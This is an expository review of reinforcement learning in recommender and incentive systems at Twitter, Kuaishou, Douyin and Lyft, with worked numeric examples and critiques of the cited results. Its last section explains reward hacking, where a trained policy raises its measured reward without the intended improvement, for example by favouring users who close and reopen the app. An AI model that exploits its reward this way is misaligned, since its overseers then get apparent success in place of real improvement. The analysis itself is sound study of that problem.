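The platform chooses k. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of responding to a celebrity and an 8% chance of responding to an old acquaintance who rarely posts. One response would add 0.05 minutes to the celebrity's use of the platform and 2 minutes to the acquaintance's. The celebrity ranks first if k is 0, but the acquaintance ranks first if k is 0.2, because the celebrity's score is then 0.101 and the acquaintance's is 0.112.

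The researchers estimate that one extra response for each of the most responsive 1% of users would add about 115,000 minutes of use in total, while one for each of the least active 1% would add about 6,100. The comparison mattered in practice because Twitter had been trying to get more engagement to its less active users. But both estimates come from the same model that identified the responsive users, and the experiment did not test this kind of targeting.

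### Investing views in a creator's growth

The two-sided score considers one response at a time. Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, ask how a platform should divide its views over the whole future if views also bring creators followers. Theirs is a formal model, solved mathematically and not learned from a log. The platform earns advertising money from each view and a continuing income from each follower, through subscriptions or tips. In the simpler version of the model, the best policy always favours the creator for whom one more view is worth most:

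value of a view = ρ × (1 + (r/δ) × g)

In this formula, ρ (rho) is the creator's ability to turn views and followers into revenue, and g is the number of new followers that a view brings. The 1 is the advertising income from the view itself. A follower pays r per unit of time, and δ (delta) is the rate at which the platform discounts later revenue. Dividing r by δ gives the present value of a follower who keeps paying forever, much as γ/(1 − γ) gave the weight of all later days in the notification example.

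In this version, g is the creator's ability multiplied by the share of potential followers the creator has not yet won. If r/δ is 2 and neither creator has any followers yet, a view is worth 2 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 10 when it goes to a star with an ability of 2, and 1.5 × (1 + 2 × 1.5) = 6 when it goes to a newcomer with an ability of 1.5. The star gets every view at first. As the star runs out of people to win over, the value of giving the star a view falls, reaching 6 when the star has half of all potential followers. From then on, the platform divides views between the two so that a view stays worth the same whichever of them gets it.

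The star's value approaches 2, which is the advertising income alone. The newcomer's value reaches 2 at 89% of their potential followers, so their following stops growing there. A creator with no followers and an ability below about 0.78 never gets a view, because even the first view would be worth less than 2. A platform that considered only immediate revenue would give even this newcomer no views.

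Word of mouth complicates the rule. If existing followers attract new ones, the value of a view to a small creator rises at first and falls only later. The best policy may then give all views to someone whose current value is *lower* than a rival's, because those views will raise it. Wang and colleagues call this a conditional reversal. It begins when the gap in value shrinks to a threshold that depends on how much the smaller creator still has to gain. They illustrate it with three creators, using r/δ = 1 and strong word of mouth:

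| Creator | Ability | Followers now, and maximum | Value of a view by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 1.8 of 2 | 5.25 |
| Climber | 2 | 1.2 of 4 | 6.90 |
| Newcomer | 1.5 | 0.2 of 2.5 | 4.12 |

In their account, the climber gets all the views first, and then the newcomer, whose value rises and falls back, gets them all. The two then share the views until the star joins them, after which the platform keeps all three values equal. However, this order depends on printed values of 7.80 for the climber and 7.48 for the newcomer, which do not follow from the formula. With the values in the table, the newcomer's value would peak at 4.67, below the star's 5.25, so the star would start sharing with the climber before the newcomer's turn came. The newcomer would still get all the views for a period, but later.

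Wang and colleagues also simulated simpler rules. The best policy earned 10 to 25% more than one that always favoured the most able creators, and the gap was widest when abilities were similar. A rule based on follower counts did best when it favoured creators with fewer followers, and came within 5 to 10% of the best policy. Ranking creators by how many followers they gained per view came closer still in most settings. This is the paper's most useful practical suggestion, because a platform could measure that number directly.

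These percentages depend on the chosen parameters, including very strong word of mouth. The model also assumes that followers never leave and that a creator's ability never changes. Most importantly for viewers, it fixes the total number of views, so nobody uses the platform less after being shown a newcomer when they would have preferred the star.

### Showing people posts that are not best for them

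*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform where watching anything, including an advertisement, takes some of a viewer's attention. Each viewer gains only from posts in the one category that interests them. Creators choose how much effort to make, and a larger audience makes more effort worthwhile. The quality of a post is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort. The platform earns money only from the attention viewers give advertisements.

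In this model, the platform earns most when it deliberately shows some viewers posts that are not worth their attention. Suppose watching a post takes 1 unit of attention and one viewer values it at only 0.8, so that viewer loses 0.2. If the larger audience leads the creator to make a better post, and ten more interested viewers each gain 0.05 as a result, their total gain of 0.5 exceeds the loss. The platform can profit from this because people who enjoy their feeds more will put up with more advertisements. The viewer who loses 0.2 stays because the feed as a whole is still worthwhile, and because viewers cannot tell what a post is worth before watching it.

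Chen and colleagues find that the exposure created by viewers' sacrifice goes to abler creators. The platform leaves out low-ability creators altogether, since getting good posts from them would take too much of other people's attention. It shows creators of middling ability mainly to viewers interested in their category, and the most able also to viewers with no interest in it. The sacrifice can therefore increase concentration, while in the model of Wang and colleagues it often helps a creator with few followers. The results differ because Wang and colleagues model extra views as bringing fewer new followers to a creator who already has most of the available ones, while in Chen and colleagues' model the effort that exposure encourages produces more when the creator is able.

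In Chen and colleagues' model, niche categories do worse if their audiences are too small to justify the effort. The effect is stronger when the platform knows less about its users, because it then directs attention more selectively towards keen viewers and able creators. Chen and colleagues infer that privacy rules could reduce the variety of posts, but do not test this against data. A platform that can also pay its creators has less need to misdirect viewers.

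### Kuaishou's value of a relationship

Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning to value exposure in its live systems, though in a narrower way than these models propose. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, describe a policy that treats each pairing of a viewer and a creator as a relationship to build up over time. The state describes the viewer, the creator and their history together, such as total watch time and gifts sent. The action is a number, a, that changes the creator's place in that viewer's feed:

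final score = ranking score × (c + w × a)ᵇ

The engineers set b, c and w. The reward is 1 each time the viewer clicks, watches properly, follows the creator or sends a virtual gift. The system learns a separate return for each action, and staff choose which of them influence the ranking.

A step in this decision process lasts until the same viewer next interacts with the same creator, which may take minutes or months. The discount factor applies once per interaction, so a gift at the next interaction counts the same whether it comes in an hour or a month.

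These values are hard to learn because the most valuable events are rare. About 3% of cases produce a click, but only 0.01% produce a gift. The network therefore shares much of what it learns across the four rewards, so that frequent clicks help it learn about gifts. The logs were also so short that the engineers could link two successive interactions between the same pair in only 47% of cases. They trained a second model to predict the next state and used its predictions to complete the training records. This lets the policy learn from a pair's first interaction before a second has happened, but part of the training data is predicted rather than observed.

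From July to October 2024, Kuaishou tested the policy on the live-streaming feed of its Kwai app. It gave the policy to 20% of users, over 20 million people, and kept the existing ranking model for the rest.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Close viewer–creator relationships | +5.85% | 1.34% to 8.93% |
| Users sending gifts each week | +5.37% | 0.11% to 8.71% |
| New followers | +8.28% | 0.91% to 14.38% |
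| Total revenue | +38.64% | 13.43% to 60.31% |

Revenue rose far more than the number of people sending gifts, so most of the gain presumably came from higher spending per person. The interval for revenue is wide, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 38.64%. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by a standard method that should put each estimate in the middle of its interval, but none of these estimates is exactly in the middle.

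In the company's main short-video feed, where the policy aimed at watch time, the effects were much smaller. A test on 20% of users in November and December 2024 raised average watch time by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention (the share of users who come back within the week) by 0.021%. Li and colleagues describe these gains as statistically significant but give no intervals. They say that a retention gain of this size means millions of additional active users, which seems too high, since 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000. In an earlier simulation built from Kuaishou's logs, the policy had increased watch time per session more than sixfold over an ordinary ranking model, so simulated gains of this kind are a poor guide to the size of live ones.

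Neither test can show whether the policy encourages creators to keep posting. All four rewards measure only what viewers do. The tests also randomised viewers, so the same creators appeared in both groups' feeds, and any extra posts they made were available to both. The rise in new followers is a total, and most of it could have gone to streamers who were already popular. To measure the policy's effect on creators, Kuaishou would have to randomise creators, as Twitter did, and report results separately for large and small ones.

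## How are limited budgets spent across users, and who is left out?

Platforms fund payments and vouchers from a budget fixed in advance. Facebook's engineers set the penalty for sending a notification by trial and negotiation, but a platform with a fixed budget can calculate the corresponding penalty for spending from that budget.

### From a budget to a price

A constrained decision process is a decision process in which each action also has a cost. The platform looks for the policy π that

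maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

where R(π) is the expected return added up over all users, C(π) is the expected total spending and B is the budget. The limit ties the users together. Whether one person should get a voucher depends on what the same money could achieve with everyone else, and with millions of users nobody can compare all the combinations.

The Lagrangian, a standard tool for such problems, gets round this by charging for spending instead of capping it:

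L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − B)

For a given λ, the term λB is the same for every policy, so the platform only has to maximise R(π) − λC(π). This is a sum over users, so the platform can treat each user separately, using the reward r − λc for an action that earns r and costs c. *SACO* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes through these steps for coupons in online shops.

The right λ is the one at which the policy that maximizes R − λC spends exactly the budget. That policy has the highest return R of any policy within the budget. Another policy with a higher return that spent no more would also have a higher R − λC, which contradicts the maximization.

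Suppose three users could each get a voucher of a different size:

| User | Cost | Gain in return | Gain per unit spent | Gain − λ × cost at λ = 1 | At λ = 1.8 | At λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| F | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.2 | −4 |

The platform gives a voucher to each user for whom the result is positive. At λ = 1, everyone gets one and spending is 7. At λ = 1.8, F no longer gets one, although F's gain is the largest of the three, and spending falls to 3. At λ = 2.5, only D, who has the highest gain per unit, still gets one.

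With a budget of 4, the platform could spend everything on F and gain 6, or give vouchers to D and E and gain 7, with one unit left over. At λ = 1.5, F's result is zero, so the platform loses nothing by also giving F a one-in-four chance of a voucher. This uses the last unit on average and raises the expected gain to 8.5. A fifth unit of budget would raise F's chance by another quarter and the expected gain by 1.5, so the budget price λ is also the value per unit of a little more budget.

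Requiring a minimum rate of return leads to the same reward, r − λc. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that must earn at least τ times what it pays out. The Lagrangian for this problem rearranges to r − λc, with λ between 0 and τ.

### Paying people to watch advertisements

Douyin, ByteDance's video app, offers users small sums for watching advertisements. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the policy that decides how much to offer. It has to name an amount, a, before anyone knows what the advertisement will earn. If the user accepts, advertisers bid for the slot and the platform earns I. The user gets the money only after watching to the end. The reward is

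r = I − λya

where y is 1 if the user finished the advertisement and 0 otherwise. If the user declines the offer, the platform earns and pays nothing.

Suppose an advertisement earns 8 cents, and 90% of users who accept an offer to watch it finish it. Half of users accept an offer of 5 cents, and 40% accept 3 cents. At λ = 1, where the reward is net profit, the higher offer is worth 0.5 × (8 − 0.9 × 5) = 1.75 cents and the lower one 0.4 × (8 − 0.9 × 3) = 2.12 cents, so the platform should offer 3 cents. At λ = 0.5, the values are 2.88 and 2.66, so it should offer 5 cents.

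This calculation leaves out how an offer affects later ones. In a sample of 100 Douyin users, people often passed over the first offer, became more willing once they had accepted one, and then lost interest. A generous offer may also raise what they expect next time. The policy therefore plans over a sequence that ends when the user declines or reaches a cap, usually between 6 and 20 offers in about an hour. Its discount factor depends on elapsed time, so a reward's weight halves with every 15 minutes of delay. The policy does not account for anything that happens the next day.

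Trying out offers on users costs money, so the engineers trained the policy offline. Their main log held about 400 million records, in which the system had randomly raised or lowered an older policy's offers by up to 50%. They also used this log to train a world model, which predicts whether a user will accept an offer and finish the advertisement, how much the advertisement will earn, and how the user's recent behaviour will look afterwards. The world model supplied up to half of the training examples by estimating the results of offers the system had not made.

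The model's errors grew quickly when it had to build on its own predictions, so the engineers had it predict only one step at a time. They also penalized offers with little support in the log, as in LinkedIn's conservative Q-learning. Without that penalty, their best method's estimated profit improvement fell from 20.8% to 3.5%.

ByteDance then ran four A/B tests one after another, each with more than 10 million devices per group. In the table, TD3+BC and IQL are offline reinforcement learning methods, and the uplift model considers only the immediate effect of an offer.

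| New policy | Policy it was tested against | Offers per user | Payments per user | Net profit per user | Offline estimate of net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | uplift model | +1.3% | +1.5%* | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| IQL | TD3+BC | −1.1% | +1.1%* | −0.9%* | −2.4% |
| IQL with world model | TD3+BC | −0.1%* | +1.5%* | +8.0% | +8.2% |
| IQL | IQL with world model | +21.8% | +0.3%* | −6.6% | −8.6% |

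*Not statistically significant.

In the last test, the engineers removed the world model and most of the gain disappeared, which makes the test a useful check. The offline estimates, which come from a separate scoring model, have the right sign each time. Zhao and colleagues warn that the scoring model and the world model use much the same inputs and may share errors. None of the tests showed a significant change in longer-term use of the app.

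Taken together, the changes in revenue, payments and profit imply that Douyin pays users roughly a fifth of what the advertisements earn.

### Who gets the money

In offline comparisons, a larger λ reduced both payments and revenue, raised net profit, and moved a larger share of the budget to users with a high return on spending. The pattern was the same for D, E and F. On Douyin, a user's return depends on both how much advertisers will pay to reach them and how readily they accept an offer. Two users who respond identically to an offer can therefore receive different amounts because advertisers will pay more to reach one of them.

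The fourth test may show the same thing in reverse. The plain IQL policy made 21.8% more offers for about the same money and earned less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had spread its payments over many users whom advertisers value little. If so, the more profitable policy leaves more of these users out. They present this as an after-the-fact interpretation, and the earlier tests give a reason for caution. Plain IQL had made slightly fewer offers than TD3+BC in the second test, and the world-model version made about as many as TD3+BC in the third. The jump in the fourth test may therefore have come from retraining IQL on newer logs.

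The engineers trained versions of the policy with λ values from 0.5 to 2.0 to find one that suits the budget. For offline comparisons, they picked the version whose estimated spending was closest to actual past spending. Separate software enforces the budget ceilings.

Kuaishou's system trains a single policy across a range of values of the price λ, which the policy takes as an input along with the user's history. Staff can therefore change the price while the system is running, without training a new policy. The offers range from 1 to 3,000 virtual coins. The model builds each amount from a few pieces, largest first, because a mistake in the large piece matters most. Douyin rewards revenue, while Kuaishou uses a learned score that also covers behavior such as how far people scroll and whether they come back.

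In a four-week A/B test, this system raised revenue by 2.56% and revenue per unit of incentive by 2.18%, which implies that payments rose by about 0.4%. Chen and colleagues say that each group contained 65% of users, which is impossible if the groups were separate. In their offline test on Kuaishou data, the return fell below its target in 12% of time windows, compared with 15 to 25% for five other methods. The right price keeps the return above its target on average, but the return can still fall short in individual periods.

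Kong and colleagues study shops rather than social platforms like Douyin and Kuaishou. Their system also takes λ as an input, but feeds it to a decision transformer, the kind of model that LinkedIn uses for notifications. A search procedure tries different values of λ until the simulated cost of everyone's coupons just fits the budget. On average, the system earned 3.60% more revenue than the alternatives, but only in simulations built from logged data. In two of the four datasets the "cost" was a visit or a click, so we can learn little about money from those results.

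The training also has a weakness. Kong and colleagues paired each logged history with ten random values of λ and trained the model to reproduce the coupon the shop had actually given. That coupon is the same for all ten values, so imitating it cannot teach the model how a higher λ should change its choice. The model also receives the amount each user will go on to cost, and its response to budgets presumably comes from that input.

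### Incentives that spread between friends

All of these systems treat one user's response as independent of another's. On a social platform, a person who accepts an offer may influence friends, who then need a smaller incentive or none.

Wu, Li and Bai (2022), in *GAC*, train a policy for this situation on simulated users. Each user repeatedly chooses among four options, one of which the platform wants to promote. An option's appeal is the user's own liking for it plus the influence of contacts who chose it last time, and an incentive adds to the appeal of the promoted option. If a user rates the promoted option at 0.3 and the best alternative at 0.6, the incentive must be more than 0.3 to change their choice. Once two contacts with an influence of 0.1 each have switched to the promoted option, any incentive above 0.1 is enough.

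The policy knows who is connected to whom, but not what people like or how strongly they influence each other. It learns by an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) proposes the incentives and another (the critic) estimates the return they will bring. When a user accepts, the reward simplifies to

2 + (people the user can influence − people who can influence the user)/N − incentive/B

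where N is the number of users and B the budget for each round. The last term is a budget price of 1/B. The middle term makes winning over a well-placed user worth more than winning over someone with few contacts, whatever either of them gets out of it.

The method won over more users than five alternatives in three networks, the smallest made up of 62 bottlenose dolphins and the largest of 889 members. Wu and colleagues took only the pattern of connections from real data and assigned preferences and strengths of influence at random, so the result shows how the algorithm performs but provides little evidence about people. They acknowledge that the method needs too much memory for a large network. It also learns by trial and error over 10,000 practice runs, which would be hard to justify with real users.

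Goindani and Neville (2020), in *Cluster-Based Social Reinforcement Learning*, divide a budget among Twitter users to encourage them to share true news. They fitted a model to Twitter data in which each post makes further posts by connected users more likely, and used it to simulate what happens when some people share more. Their reward is one of the few in this field that depends on who is reached. It multiplies each person's exposure to true news by their exposure to false news, then averages the products across people. One more true post therefore adds ten times as much to the reward when it reaches someone who has seen ten false posts as when it reaches someone who has seen one. More exposure to false news would also raise the reward, but the policy can't cause this, because it can only increase the sharing of true news and the model assumes that the two spread independently.

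Most people on a network interact with only a few others, so there is far too little data to learn how every user affects every other. Goindani and Neville therefore group users by how much the expected reward from each user changed after the last round of incentives, and by how much expected reward the platform would lose by giving that user nothing. The system learns incentive amounts for each group and updates the groups as behaviour changes. In tests on simulated activity, this earned more reward than using fixed groups or no groups.

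The system sets each user's incentive for posting by multiplying the group's amount by the user's distance from the group's average, then scaling all the results to fit the budget. A perfectly typical member of a group would therefore get nothing, while someone who responds unusually badly gets as much as someone who responds unusually well if both are equally far from the average.

### When people change whether or not they get help

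In many allocation problems, the platform can help at most K people in each round. For example, a team might be able to telephone 50 people a week. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Each person is an "arm" that the platform can pull or leave alone. In a classic bandit problem, an arm changes only when somebody pulls it. The arms are restless when people's situations also change while nobody is attending to them. Formally, each person has a state, and the probabilities for their next state depend on whether the platform helps them.

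Computing the exact best policy is impractical for more than a few people, so the usual method calculates, for each person, the price of help at which helping and not helping would be equally good. This price is called the Whittle index, after the mathematician Peter Whittle. The platform then helps the K people with the highest index. This rule is not always optimal, but it often comes close when there are many people.

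Take users who are either active, which earns a reward of 1 a week, or lapsed, which earns nothing. A call affects only lapsed users. It raises the chance of returning the next week from p₀ to p₁, and an active user stays active with probability q. For a lapsed user the index is

γ(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − γ(q − p₀))

This is the discounted uplift of a call multiplied by the value of having the user active instead of lapsed. With γ = 0.9:

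| Lapsed user | Chance of returning without and with a call | Chance of staying once active | Uplift of a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| H | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

A team with time for one call a week calls G before H, who is more likely to respond but tends to drift away again. J gets a call only in a week when neither G nor H has lapsed, so in a large population with many people like G and H, J may never be called.

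Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, faces much the same problem with coupons, although its limit is on the average rate of coupons. Riders become more or less regular whether or not they receive one. Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, sort riders into eight states by how recently and how often they have ridden and how much they have spent. Each week the policy decides whether to give a rider a coupon. With so few states and only two actions, the engineers can solve the constrained problem exactly by linear programming, a method for maximising a sum under limits.

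In estimates from a year of records, a coupon nearly tripled the immediate reward from riders who had ridden seldom but spent a lot before they stopped riding. It barely changed the reward from the most regular riders. Among recent riders who rode seldom but spent a lot, a coupon more than doubled the chance of becoming one of the most regular riders.

The learned policy therefore moved coupons away from regular riders, partly to lapsed riders who used to spend a lot and partly to newcomers who might form a habit. A policy that considered only the current week would have favoured lapsed riders over new ones, because their immediate uplift was larger. The learned policy planned ahead and favoured new riders instead. With no limit on coupons, it gave them to riders in every state, so riders were left out because coupons were limited.

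Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate that the policy would raise the long-term value of riders by 19% over Lyft's past practice and by 8% over the short-sighted policy. Both figures come from a model fitted to 16 later weeks of records, and no A/B test has confirmed them. They also depend on Lyft having recorded everything that influenced both who got coupons and how riders then behaved.

### What a guarantee would cost

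When the objective is a plain sum of gains across users, it makes no difference who receives them. A policy that adds one visit for each of a hundred people scores the same as one that adds ten visits for each of ten. People who respond little therefore get little, whatever the reason. They may have no use for the platform, they may be ill, or they may never answer calls but would have read a letter.

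Cautious offline training can make this worse. It lowers the estimated value of offers that are rare in the log, so a group that an old policy neglected may keep receiving few offers.

A platform can instead set a minimum for a group of users. The method of Ramachandiran and colleagues can reserve part of the spending for a particular group, or guarantee that a group receives some action, such as a coupon, at least a certain share of the time. Linear programming shows how much return the company would lose if either minimum were slightly stricter, just as it does for a slightly smaller budget. Their reported results for Lyft vary the limit on coupons but do not test either kind of minimum.

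The vouchers for D, E and F show how guaranteeing a user a minimum chance can reduce the total gain. With a budget of 4, the best policy gave F a one-in-four chance of a voucher. If the platform guarantees F an even chance, F's voucher costs 2 units on average and D's still costs 1, which leaves 1 unit to give E an even chance as well. The expected gain falls from 8.5 to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Each extra ten percentage points for F reduces the expected gain by 0.2, because the money comes from E, who gains more from each unit spent.

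Stated like this, the loss from guaranteeing fairness looks modest, and managers can argue about a definite number. But that number is measured in the same units as the reward, so it includes the revenue or visits given up and leaves out whatever a voucher is worth to F. A guarantee also protects only the groups that somebody thought to define, and within a protected group, the policy still picks the people who bring the most reward.

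The alternative is to change the objective so that the first unit a person gains counts for more than the tenth. One common choice is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of people's gains. Suppose there are 4 units to spend, and one user gains 3 for each unit while another gains 1. A policy that maximises the plain sum spends all 4 units on the first user, for a total gain of 12. With logarithms, each user gets 2 units and the total gain is 8, a third less. Nobody can end up with nothing, because the logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero.

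## How is a reward built from what users do, and how can it be exploited?

Whether a platform adds up its users' gains directly or adds up their logarithms, it needs a number for each gain. Its designers build that number from recorded behaviour, choosing which signals to count, how much weight to give each, how far ahead to look, and how to credit a decision for a result that arrives days later. Each choice leaves some difference between the reward and what the designers want. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it can produce policies that exploit this difference. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

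### Choosing signals and weights

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a system that Kuaishou runs in its video feed. For each candidate video, models predict eight responses, including how long the user will watch and whether they will like, forward or comment on it. The feed ranks videos by a weighted sum of these predictions, much as X does.

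A small change in one weight can reverse the order. Suppose a feed counts only long views, with a weight of 1, and comments:

| Video | Chance of a long view | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 1 | Score if a comment has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.50 | 0.02 | **0.52** | 0.54 |
| Argument about parking | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.60** |

The order changes when the weight on comments passes 1.25, although the predictions stay the same.

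Engineers can set such weights by hand or search for them automatically. RLUR's policy instead chooses all eight weights, each between 0 and 4, whenever the app asks for six more videos. Somebody still has to define the reward that the policy tries to maximise. Part of RLUR's reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Taken literally, this means a new follow counts as much as one extra second of viewing. RLUR's reward doesn't subtract anything for a dislike, but Kuaishou's later reward for notifications does.

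### Crediting a decision for what follows

YouTube's 2019 recommender used a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of first estimating Q. The method makes each logged recommendation more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. A video therefore gets credit for everything the user did afterward, including things the video didn't cause, and only a very large log averages out these coincidences. Because older policies had produced the log, YouTube also reweighted the log's records, much as LinkedIn did to evaluate a new notification policy.

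That reward came from engagement. Google later tried to add satisfaction to the reward of a recommender of the same type. It asked people in surveys to rate items they had watched. Because few people answer surveys, it trained a second network to predict the missing ratings and included the predictions in the reward. The reward came closer to what people say they want, but it also included the network's errors.

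Retention is harder to credit than watch time. A user may see a hundred videos, leave, and come back the next afternoon, and no record shows which video, if any, brought them back. Cai and colleagues assign the whole time until return to the last request of the visit and zero to the earlier ones. The Bellman equation then carries the number backwards through the visit. The policy tries to make this sum as *small* as possible:

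T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after the next visit, and so on. The discount factor is 0.95 between visits and 1 between requests within a visit. If the engineers had used 0.95 for every request, the time until return would have counted for only 36% of its value at a request twenty steps before the end of a visit.

Future gaps are discounted by visit, so the horizon in days depends on how often a person opens the app. A gap ten visits ahead counts for about 60% as much as the present one. Ten visits ahead is tomorrow for someone who opens the app ten times a day, but ten days away for a daily visitor. The sum also doesn't measure what happens during a visit, so a policy scores best when users close the app and reopen it a minute later, whether or not this serves them well.

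### Delay, noise and bias in RLUR

The time until a user returns is known only hours or days later, so a policy that learned from it alone would get little feedback. RLUR adds an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, on the grounds that engagement and returning are correlated. It also adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations. One network is trained to reproduce the output of another, fixed network from the user's viewing history, and its error is large on kinds of history that were rare in its training. The bonus is the size of this error, which encourages the policy to explore.

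Separate networks estimate the future time until the user returns and the future immediate reward, and the policy's training objective gives both estimates a weight of 1. A system built for retention is therefore still trained to increase watch time directly.

The policy may also have changed considerably by the time a result comes in, which makes training unstable. Cai and colleagues say they give less weight to records that differ more from what the current policy would do. Their printed formula can only raise a record's weight, so it presumably contains a misprint.

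Much of the variation in return times has nothing to do with the feed. To reduce this noise, RLUR divides the actual return time by a predicted one. A model estimates the chance that the user will return within a threshold time, set so that 60% of returns are quicker. If the threshold is 10 hours and user K has an 80% chance of returning sooner, K's average return time must be at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. RLUR uses this lower bound as its prediction. For user L, who has a 20% chance, the prediction is 8 hours. If K returns after 3 hours and L after 4, K's ratio is 3/2 = 1.5 and L's is 4/8 = 0.5. Lower is better, so L's visit counts as more successful, although L stayed away longer.

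RLUR caps the result at 3 so that a few extreme cases cannot dominate training. K reaches the cap after six hours, so a week's absence counts the same as a six-hour one. A user who never comes back has no return time, and Cai and colleagues do not explain how the system records such users.

Very active users return quickly whatever they see, and they tend to dominate the training data. To reduce this bias, RLUR trains one policy for highly active users and another for the rest.

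The engineers first tested the system on simulated users. They built the simulator from KuaiRand, a public set of Kuaishou logs, with one part that predicts when a user leaves and another that predicts the day of return. They compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method, or CEM, which tries many sets of weights and repeatedly searches around the best ones, and with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

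| Method, on simulated users | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| Return-time reward only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Return-time reward only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Looking beyond the next return shortened the average gap by 2.0%, and handling delay, noise and bias shortened it by another 3.5%.

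In a live test against CEM, users ended up opening the app 0.45% more often, and daily active users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. The simulated gain in next-day retention was more than fifty times the live one. The live effects grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply over the next 20 and then levelled off. Cai and colleagues do not explain the sharp rise. They also give no confidence intervals, only a rule of thumb that a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on a platform of this size. Still, the test ran for more than 100 days, far longer than most in this field, and a one-week test would have missed most of the effect.

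### Later retention systems and their simulator

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, take a different approach to credit. An ordinary policy looks for the best action. A generative flow network learns to produce each possible visit with a probability proportional to its reward, so it keeps some variety. The reward of a visit is

R × exp(α × the sum of its immediate rewards)

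R is higher when the user returns sooner, and in the live system it was one divided by the time until return. The network learns a "flow" for every state, which is the amount of reward that passes through it. Training requires the flow leaving a state to match the flow arriving at the next, after adjusting for the immediate reward earned between them. This divides the credit for the user's return among the steps that led to it, working backwards from the end of the visit.

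The formula sets how much extra watching makes up for a slower return. With α = 1, an extra 0.69 units of immediate reward doubles the value of a visit, enough to make up for the user staying away twice as long. In simulations, an α near 1 worked best for both clicks and return times. Dropping the immediate reward lengthened return times by 4.7% and cut the click rate by 45%, so the simulated users' clicks carried some information about whether they would come back.

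*AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in users' habits. On the platform studied, the average chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. AURO adds a network that groups situations by how well the current policy is likely to do in them, which helps the policy detect that conditions have changed. When AURO explores, it generates several options and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, to avoid options likely to drive users away.

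Both papers report their largest gains in KuaiSim, a simulator of short-video users whose components for leaving and returning are similar to RLUR's. Liu and colleagues cut the average time until return from RLUR's 1.79 days to 1.50 with KuaiRand data, and from 1.72 to 1.48 with film ratings from MovieLens. In a version of KuaiSim with changing users, AURO cut it from 1.71 days to 1.53. Xue and colleagues also tested AURO on MovieLens without the simulator, assuming that people who rate films higher come back sooner. AURO's lead over RLUR in that test was well within the random variation.

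The simulators do not even agree about the older methods. TD3 did slightly better than CEM in the tests of RLUR and AURO, but in those of Liu and colleagues its users took 2.38 days to return, against 1.89 for CEM. Rawat lists dependence on accurate simulators among the main limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. The live gains were much smaller:

| System and its live comparison | Change in retention | Change in watch time or time in the app |
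|---|---|---|
| RLUR, against CEM | +0.053% next day | not reported |
| Flow network, against fixed weights | +0.015% next day | +0.558% |
| Flow network, against an existing reinforcement learning system | +0.002% next day (not significant) | +0.224% |
| AURO, against RLUR | +0.014% over seven days | +0.026% |

The flow network did better among less active users, whose next-day retention rose by 0.069% and 0.056% in its two tests. In both tests, watch time rose far more than overall retention. AURO's two-week test covered about 25 million active users a day, and its retention gain would amount to at most about 3,450 of them. The margin of error on that gain was also large, at 0.009% either way. Comments rose by 0.84%, so AURO changed how people responded to videos much more than whether they came back.

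### Training a recommender on another model's scores

The retention systems choose weights for other models' predictions. Some newer recommenders, including Kuaishou's notification model, generate recommendations by producing, piece by piece, the code that identifies a product or video. Engineers first train the generator on logged behavior to predict what each person chose next. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, often using a reward model to score its suggestions.

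A common training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The generator suggests a group of items for the same user, the reward model scores them, and each item's score becomes

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes items that score above the group's average more likely and items below it less likely. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 become about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Because only differences within the group matter, nearly equal scores such as 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 still become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Differences that may be pure error therefore affect training almost as strongly as real ones.

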